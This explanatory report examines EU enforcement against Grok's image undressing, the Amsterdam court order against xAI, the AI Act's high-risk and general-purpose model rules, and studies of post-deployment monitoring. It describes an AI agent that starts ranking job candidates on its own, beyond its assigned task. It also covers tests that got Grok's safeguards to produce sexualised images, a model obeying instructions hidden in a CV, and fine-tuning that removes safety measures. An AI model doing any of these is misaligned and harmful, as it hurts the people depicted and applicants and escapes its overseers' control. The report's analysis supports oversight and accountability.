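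The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the formal investigation on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network, and whether it sent the Commission a report on those risks before deploying them. A failure to send the report should be much easier to prove than an inadequate assessment, because the Commission knows what it received but could argue with X for years over how thorough an assessment was. X could reply that the feature was not important enough to require a report, but that is hard to defend for a tool that let users alter any picture on the network.

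Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it said X had the necessary controls. The reports also treated the protection of minors mainly as checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

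Vergnolle examined the three versions of Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate service belonging to xAI. Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing for the Grok account, which replies to users on X. It is less obvious for the standalone app, though the app's button for sharing images on X creates a risk for the network too. If platforms could leave out whatever a sister company supplies, they could keep their riskiest features out of their reports.

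The DSA has a check on this kind of self-assessment. Every year the platform must pay an independent auditor to examine whether it has met its obligations, including the duty to assess risks. The platform must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Its opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor makes recommendations, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.

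These rules on independence are stricter than New York City's for hiring software, but an annual audit comes too late for a feature that does much of its harm in its first two weeks. X's obligations began in August 2023 and its audits have followed a yearly cycle since, so an audit covering the December 2025 launch would not normally be complete until the second half of 2026. Earlier auditors could have objected that the risk reports left Grok out, but only if they had compared the reports with the service as users saw it, instead of just checking the risks X had chosen to list.

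Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the Commission's case was still pending, and that the US government was pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly. The next formal step would be preliminary findings, to which X could reply. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also dated 3 December, announced preliminary findings over scam advertisements in a case the Commission had opened in April 2024. If the Grok case took as long, X would receive preliminary findings in the late summer of 2028. In a final decision, the Commission could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

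In urgent cases, the DSA lets the Commission order temporary measures before it reaches a final decision, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to users. The Commission does not appear to have used this power over Grok.

### Why the Amsterdam judge doubted the fix

Offlimits, which works to prevent online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were acting too slowly, Jahangir reports. It wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop generating and distributing undressing images and child sexual abuse material, and at first got no reply. It then started summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can quickly issue a provisional order if the claim is urgent and sufficiently plausible.

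The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images. The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said its tests showed that Grok still did. The lawyers asked which account and tool Offlimits had used, and for the exact instructions, dates and results. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and produced a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. It sent examples to the companies on 11 March, and the hearing took place the next day.

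Both sides told the judge that they wanted to prevent these images. They disagreed about whether the companies had done enough, and the judge found several reasons to doubt it:

- The companies said that making child sexual abuse material with Grok was impossible, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance.
- They described safeguards for Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not for the standalone app.
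- They did not dispute that Grok had made the video of 9 March without checking for consent.
- They had repeated Offlimits' instructions and reported that Grok on X refused them. The judge considered this insufficient.
- They had not tested instructions that mentioned under-age people, because the law prohibits it, yet they were certain that Grok would refuse them.

The judge treated the denial and the video as events of the same day, but the denial he quoted comes from the letter of 6 March, three days earlier. This hardly weakens the point, since the companies still held that position at the hearing.

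The judge did not elaborate on why repeating the instructions was insufficient, but good reasons support his view. An image generator can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. The companies tested Grok only on X, although it could be reached in other ways. They had also received Offlimits' examples the day before the hearing, so they could have blocked just those.

Offlimits' evidence was thin by the standards of an audit. It consisted of screenshots from one day's testing and did not show how often the safeguards failed. The evidence included images of a fictional girl who Offlimits said looked about 14, and the judge did not decide whether they were illegal. But the companies had made an absolute claim, which a single counterexample can refute. If they had claimed that the safeguards stopped 99.9 per cent of such requests, Offlimits might have needed thousands of tests to challenge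 the figure.

The ban on testing with under-age subjects is a problem for honest developers. A company that gets Grok to produce illegal images of children during a test may be committing a crime, and so may a regulator or a charity. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal route for authorised organisations to carry out such tests. Without one, developers have no direct evidence that their safeguards against this material work.

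### An order against the result

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the country. It did not tell xAI how to change Grok to comply. X may not offer Grok on its network while xAI is in breach. The order covers xAI, the American company X Corp and X's Dublin company, and each must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The court also required the companies to confirm in writing how they had complied, and Jahangir reports that they had ten working days to do so.

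An order of this kind suits a product that changes often. If the court had instead required xAI to install a particular filter, xAI might later have replaced the model behind it, and users might have found prompts that worked on the new model but that the filter missed. The images would then return while xAI was still obeying the order. Under the actual order, xAI would be in breach from the first such image. The court does not need to understand the new model or hold another hearing on its design, and xAI can choose whatever method works best.

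The order also makes the company responsible for checking each new version, which it has the best access to. Offlimits only has to show that Grok produced a prohibited image, whereas in the Waymo case NHTSA had to assess whether a repair described in a recall report had worked.

The main objection is that the order requires near-perfection. CCDH's estimate implies about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If users kept making as many requests and a filter stopped 999 out of every 1,000, about 270 images would still get through daily. If one in 100 of those showed somebody living in the Netherlands, xAI would be in breach on most days even with this filter. The judge answered that the companies would owe nothing if their claim of impossibility was true. This is a fair reply to these defendants but would be harsh on a developer that had been frank about its error rate. Such a developer could still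 comply by switching off the editing of photographs of people, though this would also block many harmless uses.

A daily penalty also works only if somebody detects the breach. Offlimits has the expertise to test Grok and a financial reason to do so, since it receives the money. That could tempt a claimant to exaggerate, but the companies can ask a Dutch court to decide whether they owe a penalty. The cap is a weakness because each company reaches it after 100 days and could then continue the breach without owing more, unless a court raised the cap.

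Collecting the money should be easier than it was from Clearview AI, because one of the three companies is in Ireland. Under EU law, Irish courts can enforce a Dutch penalty once a Dutch court has set the total. No appeal against the order appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The order may reach well beyond the Netherlands. Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can comply only by withdrawing the undressing function everywhere. In practice this seems right unless xAI finds a way to identify Dutch residents, which would raise the same privacy problem as sorting Clearview's database by country. The judge was more cautious about images of fictional children, ruling that a Dutch court could not decide whether distributing them outside the Netherlands was lawful. This part of the order therefore does not bind X Corp, which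 runs the network outside Europe.

The speed of the case limited the order, which is provisional, awards no compensation to victims, and leaves open whether xAI is liable for the images. A regulator that wants to impose a large fine has to establish much more.

### Who answers for the image

The companies argued in Amsterdam that the user makes the picture and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. On this reasoning, a court can order a company to fix its product without first working out how much of the fault lies with thousands of anonymous users.

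xAI has since tried to put the blame on a user in court. In July it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026) gives figures from the case. xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American centre that collects reports of child abuse material, and that these had contributed to at least 244 arrests.

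Those arrests are a benefit, and people who deliberately make such images deserve punishment. But the figures describe what xAI did after users tried to misuse Grok. They do not show how many attempts succeeded, which is the number its safeguards are supposed to reduce. Three teenagers in Tennessee had already sued xAI in March, alleging that flaws in Grok's design let users get around its restrictions, and the city of Baltimore sued the same month.

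In July, Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent protections into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The case could test whether a court will order xAI to add safeguards, which Ofcom cannot do for images made by the standalone chatbot.

Since 1 August, Minnesota law has prohibited websites, apps and other services from enabling people to make fake nude images of identifiable people without their consent. xAI is challenging the law as too broad and a violation of free speech, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Nem sikerült felfüggesztenie az xAI-nak Minnesota szexuális deepfake-eket tiltó törvényét*. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

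### The EU ban on undressing tools

On the morning of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The ban became part of the EU AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

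Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. The Dutch case supports her doubts, because the judge relied on the GDPR and the ordinary law of civil wrongs without needing a rule about AI. But the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large services, so it does not cover the many small apps made solely to undress people in photos. The ban also gives public authorities a way to act directly against a developer such as xAI, so victims do not have to depend on a non-profit with the money and expertise to sue.

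The ban will probably be easier to enforce against the small apps than against Grok. If an app advertises that it undresses people, the advertising is evidence of its purpose. With a general image generator, the authority will have to test whether the safeguards work, as Offlimits did, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

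## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The ban on undressing tools is one of a few prohibitions in the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A much longer part of the Act deals with high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The approach comes from EU product-safety law, under which the developer checks its product before selling it and public authorities inspect products already on the market. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

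### A CV-ranking tool and its deadlines

Suppose a Danish company develops a tool that ranks CVs for entry-level shop jobs, and a Spanish supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model. Under the Act, the Danish company is the "provider" and the supermarket chain is the "deployer". The legal role of provider can pass to someone else.

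The hiring tool is high-risk because hiring is one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. The others, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, include biometrics, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. AI can also be high-risk as part of a product that other EU safety laws cover, such as a medical device or a lift.

A developer can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so the CV tool would not qualify. The European Commission was due to explain the classification rules by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May, and took comments until 23 June, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

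The new deadlines come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Authorities begin enforcing the parts of the Act already in force |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, including the CV tool |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
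| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

The articles on monitoring, incident reports and inspections have little effect on high-risk systems for now. The amendments did not postpone these articles, but they mostly concern compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. Some of the other countries may have had an unlisted authority, and more may have named one since. National authorities formally began work on 2 August, according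 to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The amendments also protect older products. If the developer lawfully puts one copy of the CV tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to release products early and to describe later updates as minor. The Act's preamble equates a "significant" change with a "substantial modification", but the test for a substantial modification compares a change with the product's first conformity assessment, which an older tool will never have had.

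### What the developer does before selling the tool

The developer must prepare technical documentation that describes what the tool is for, how it works, what data went into it, how accurate it is for different groups, and how a person can oversee it. The developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the tool goes on sale.

The tool must also record events automatically so that an investigator can trace how it operated. The developer and the supermarket must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a discrimination case, and much less than the four years California requires of employers. A Spanish applicant who sues after a year may find that the logs of her application have been deleted, unless another law or the supermarket's own policy required longer storage.

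The developer of a hiring tool then carries out the conformity assessment itself. It compares the tool's design, documentation and quality controls with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor. Legislators limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with this kind of product. As a result, no independent body has to examine the hiring tool before it starts ranking people. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale.

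Finally, the developer registers the tool in a public EU database. A developer that claims the exemption for low-risk systems must register too, though the 2026 amendments shortened the form. The database should make it easier than in New York City to find out which hiring tools exist. But private employers do not have to register their use of a tool, so an applicant cannot look up whether the supermarket uses one. She relies on the supermarket to tell her, as it must, that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her.

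### Monitoring and incident reports

*Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of part of the Act, contains the rules that apply after the sale. Article 72 requires the developer to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance throughout its life, so that the developer can judge whether the tool still meets the requirements. Much of this data will have to come from the supermarket, which knows whom it interviewed and hired.

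Checking for bias also requires knowing which groups applicants belong to. New York City's auditors often lacked this information. The 2026 amendments let developers and deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. Developers and deployers must protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity, so the data will still have gaps.

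Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the CV tool could be reportable even though nobody was physically hurt. The normal deadline is 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

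These deadlines are easier to apply to a crash than to discrimination. Suppose the supermarket notices in March that the tool gives low scores to people with career breaks. In April the developer confirms that this affects women more than men, and in June its lawyers conclude that the difference is probably unlawful. The developer could argue that it became aware of the incident only in June. An authority would have good reason to choose an earlier date, because otherwise a slow investigation would postpone the report.

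After an incident, the developer must investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule would have suited the Grok case, in which the companies kept changing the feature. A developer can usually protect both users and the evidence by saving a copy of the faulty version before installing a fix.

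### What inspectors can demand

The market surveillance authority inspects products on sale. (If the Danish company had also built the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the tool instead.) Article 74 gives the authority full access, remotely if necessary, to the developer's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the tool. Under the EU's general law on product inspections, the authority can also visit premises unannounced, obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

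Access to source code is more restricted. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements.
- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

An inspector would therefore start by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in one detail, such as a career break, and by reading the developer's own test results. If the scores differed and the documents did not explain why, she could ask for the code. This order protects trade secrets and will often be the quickest approach. But the code may not explain the scores, because they depend mainly on the model's weights. Article 74 does not mention weights, though the general power to demand technical data may cover them. If the inspector needs information about the general-purpose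 model and cannot get it, she can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

Under the original Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could request a company's documentation directly. Since the 2026 amendments, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must respond "without undue delay". This spares companies duplicate requests, but an equality body may wait a long time in a country where the market surveillance authority is weak or doesn't exist. These bodies keep any separate powers they have under other laws to approach the company directly.

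If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the developer to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it by a set deadline of no more than 15 working days. The fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Act does not prescribe how to test the corrected tool, but an inspector could repeat the comparison with CVs the developer has not seen.

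### When a changed tool needs a new assessment

The law treats a high-risk system as new after a substantial modification, so the system needs another conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the developer assessed the system.

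Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. American medical devices have similar change control plans, but the FDA has to authorise them. The Danish company writes and approves its own list of foreseen changes.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that developers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. He wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. A broad assessment costs more at the start but covers more later changes. A developer might write something as vague as "regular improvements to the model" and treat every update as foreseen. An authority should reject that, because a developer cannot have assessed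 the risks of a change it has not described.

Under the EU's guide to its product rules, which Schnurr cites, a new assessment after a change does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

Someone other than the original developer can also make the change. Under Article 25, a reseller, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a system if it does any of the following:

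- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The new provider becomes responsible for assessing, documenting and monitoring the system. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system but must still help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. An authority can fine it for refusing.

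This duty to help does not apply if the original developer clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore write "not for recruitment" in its terms and have no duty to help an employer that builds a CV screener on the product. The Commission's draft guidelines limit this tactic. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules through its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote high-risk uses.

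### Four changes to the tool

The following changes to the CV tool are adapted from Schnurr's examples.

| Change | Made by | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on recent applications | Developer | No, if it planned the retraining and the results stay within set limits |
| New scoring weights and a different cut-off | Supermarket | Probably not, if the developer assessed that range of settings |
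| A newer general-purpose model | Developer | Depends on whether it planned and assessed such a swap |
| Use for promotions, with added video analysis | Supermarket | Almost certainly, which makes the supermarket the provider |

Suppose the first assessment allowed yearly retraining as long as the tool found at least 85 per cent of the candidates whom experienced recruiters considered suitable, and women's shortlisting rate was at least 0.90 of men's. The 2029 version finds 88 per cent of suitable candidates, up from 86, but women's shortlisting rate falls to 0.87 of men's, which is below the limit. The developer therefore cannot treat the new version as a foreseen change and should withhold it or assess it again.

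**Settings.** The supermarket uses the developer's settings screen to give more weight to previous shop experience and lower the shortlist cut-off. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the results for different groups, as raising the cut-off did for the bank in the earlier loan example. If the developer assessed only one cut-off but let customers choose any, a supermarket could in theory become the provider by choosing a different one. That would be harsh on a customer who used the product as designed. The sensible solution is for the developer to assess the whole range it offers, or lock any settings it has not assessed.

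The company that supplies the general-purpose model may withdraw the old version, which forces the developer to switch to a new one. Schnurr leaves open whether this switch is a substantial modification. If the first assessment set out the tests that any replacement must pass, the developer can reasonably argue that it foresaw the switch. But a new model can fail in ways those tests did not cover, for example by following an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. The Act requires the developer and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The developer would be wise to include advance notice of new versions in that agreement.

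The supermarket starts using the tool to choose which employees to promote. It feeds the tool attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Annex III lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, and the developer never tested the tool on this kind of data. If nobody foresaw these changes, the supermarket becomes the provider and must carry out a conformity assessment, with the developer's help. If the video feature infers emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would normally prohibit it.

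Other changes are harder to classify. Schnurr considers it unclear whether extending a hiring tool from shop jobs to every job at the company would change its intended purpose, because the tool would still be used for hiring. He also describes a company that gives all its staff a general chatbot, which some personnel staff use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If the threshold for a change of purpose were low, thousands of employers could unknowingly become providers of high-risk systems. But if summaries never counted, a company could use the chatbot to select which facts a recruiter sees and still escape the rules. A reasonable line would be the point at which recruiters rely on the chatbot's comparisons to decide whom to interview.

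The rule fits AI agents even less well. An agent with access to a company's files might start ranking job candidates on its own while carrying out a broader task. Article 25 depends on somebody changing the intended purpose, but in this case nobody chose to use the agent for hiring. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on such cases and for lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

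### When two systems count as the same

Under the EU AI Act, an updated system is legally the same system unless it has been substantially modified. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that the Act has no equivalent test for whether two systems that exist at the same time count as the same system, and mostly leaves that question to other product laws.

Whether differently configured versions of an AI system count as one product could matter a great deal to an inspector. Suppose a developer has sold a CV-screening tool to 60 employers with different settings, and some of them have added their own data. If a Spanish authority finds that a supermarket's version discriminates against older applicants, it needs to know whether the finding also applies to a hotel chain's version, and whether one conformity assessment covered both. The developer has an interest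 in treating all the versions as one product when it presents a good test result, but as different products when someone finds a fault.

Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements, such as accuracy and fairness, and meet them to the same degree. He applies the same conditions to one system at two different times. Under this approach, the developer would have to state each version's purpose and requirements precisely enough for an auditor to compare them.

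The third condition is the weak point. Ferrario combines the requirements into an overall level of trustworthiness, so a gain in accuracy could offset a loss in fairness, depending on the formula. Two versions with the same overall level might treat older applicants very differently. An authority would do better to compare the versions on each requirement and extend a finding only to versions that share the component that caused the fault. Ferrario presents his proposal as a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody has tested it as a compliance procedure.

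A system can also become less safe without changing. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthetics and watch for complications. The first program's developer recalibrates it under a planned update, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now represents a different level of risk, so the program that watches for complications may raise its alarms too late. No program has undergone a substantial modification, so none needs a new assessment. Article 72 requires developers to monitor interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but each developer sees only its own program.

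### Whether monitoring would find the faults

Article 72 has no enforcement record to show how well it works, so researchers have looked at past incidents and a hiring system already in use.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It used automated keyword searches to look for signs that the companies had done what the AI Act and two other sets of rules would require. The searches found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 in 77.1 per cent of the incidents, and no sign of a report in 82.9 per cent of the cases where the duty to report serious incidents would have applied.

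These figures do not measure rates of lawbreaking, because the duties were not in force for high-risk systems and the database covers incidents worldwide. Press reports also seldom describe a company's internal monitoring. A more reliable finding is that outsiders, such as journalists, users and regulators, revealed 95 per cent of the incidents, though this share is probably too high for AI failures in general, because a fault that a company quietly finds and fixes may never enter the database.

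The study also reports that 87.5 per cent of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act, against 5.3 per cent of the others. As evidence for internal monitoring, this comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of compliance with Article 72. Companies detected only 24 of the incidents themselves, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with monitoring may be better run in other ways.

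An audit in Barcelona shows in more detail how a fault in hiring can escape notice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records, dated September 2017 to September 2022, from Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and then choose a shortlist.

Men and women did about equally well overall, but not in every part of the process. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 of men's, just below the American four-fifths threshold, which has no equivalent in EU law. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though there were only 285 of them. People aged 55 and over were absent from the records, although they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5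 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the findings of a single audit could have depended heavily on its date.

The audit could not establish what caused these differences. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24 per cent did not state gender. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's method of matching and ranking candidates. The agency also kept no record of the search terms its staff chose, the candidates the platform left out, or the reasons for choosing one person over another.

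The AI Act would fill some of these gaps. If TalentClue counted as high-risk, the platform would have to keep logs, and an inspector could demand its documentation and test data. But the Act's requirements concern the AI system more than the staff who use it. Even if the platform passed its conformity assessment, an employee could make the agency's shortlists unfair by typing in a search term that disadvantages older people. To find such a problem, an employer has to record its staff's choices as well as the software's output.

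Developers also lack agreed methods for monitoring. In 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) concluded that best practices and validated methods were still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do about an anomaly. They also said that companies in the supply chain shared information poorly. Employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, which the employer cannot monitor.

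The NIST report collects opinions and does not measure how often monitoring fails. It also focuses on generative AI, which is harder to monitor than a tool with countable results. The developer of a CV ranker can at least compare shortlisting rates between groups every month. The lack of shared information is a more serious problem for such a tool, as the Barcelona audit shows. The Commission's guidance could help by specifying what data deployers should send back and how often, but it is due only three months before the duty begins for hiring tools.

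### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine a company but does not compensate the people its product harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for some kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

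The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs online, except for free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes companies liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires. If a 2028 update makes insulin-dosing software recommend too much, for example, the company can no longer defend itself, as it could under the old rules, by arguing that the software was sound when sold. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as it can become a provider under Article 25.

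Claimants also get help with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a patient win compensation. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant may need to show only that this was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

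The directive will do little for job applicants whom a CV-screening tool rejects. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data, but discrimination or the loss of a possible job is not enough by itself. A rejected applicant has to rely mainly on equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must generally prove that there was none. The AI Act gives her a right to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her, but no right to other applicants' results, which she would need for a comparison. An equality body could request the developer's test results through the market surveillance authority, if her country has a functioning one.

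## The EU AI Office and general-purpose models

Many AI products, like the CV-ranking tool in the previous section, run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. National authorities will inspect most of the products, but the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on the models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent formal requests for information but had not announced an investigation, an evaluation or a fine under these rules.

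A single enforcer makes sense because the same model reaches every EU country, often inside thousands of products. If 27 authorities each tested it, they would duplicate work that few people can do and might reach conflicting conclusions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points to the GDPR, whose enforcement has suffered because some national authorities lack resources and apply the rules inconsistently. Under central enforcement, however, no national authority can take over a case if the AI Office is slow.

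### Which models the rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

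Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the group.

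A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters, or weights, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is above the threshold. Training it on 5 trillion tokens would take 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the threshold. The rule's main advantage is that a company can make this calculation before training starts. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods can produce a capable model with less compute.

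Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, a third is 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Modification | Compute | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm trains the model further on 500 million tokens of contracts | 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% | No |
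| Rival developer trains it further on 6 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |

The guideline spares ordinary customers a heavy burden, but it can miss dangerous changes. The harmful fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues described takes far less than a third of the original compute, so a company that used it to remove a powerful model's safety measures would not become the provider. The test for high-risk systems would handle this case better because it depends on how a change affects compliance or purpose.

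### The Code of Practice

The Act states the providers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Grok's developer signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

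Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. Christoph notes that the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send other companies more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a signature does not show that a company keeps its commitments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims, such as those about compute use and test results. Until it does, compliance with the Code will depend largely on first-party audits.

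### From a request to a fine

Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts to do this and can demand access to the model.

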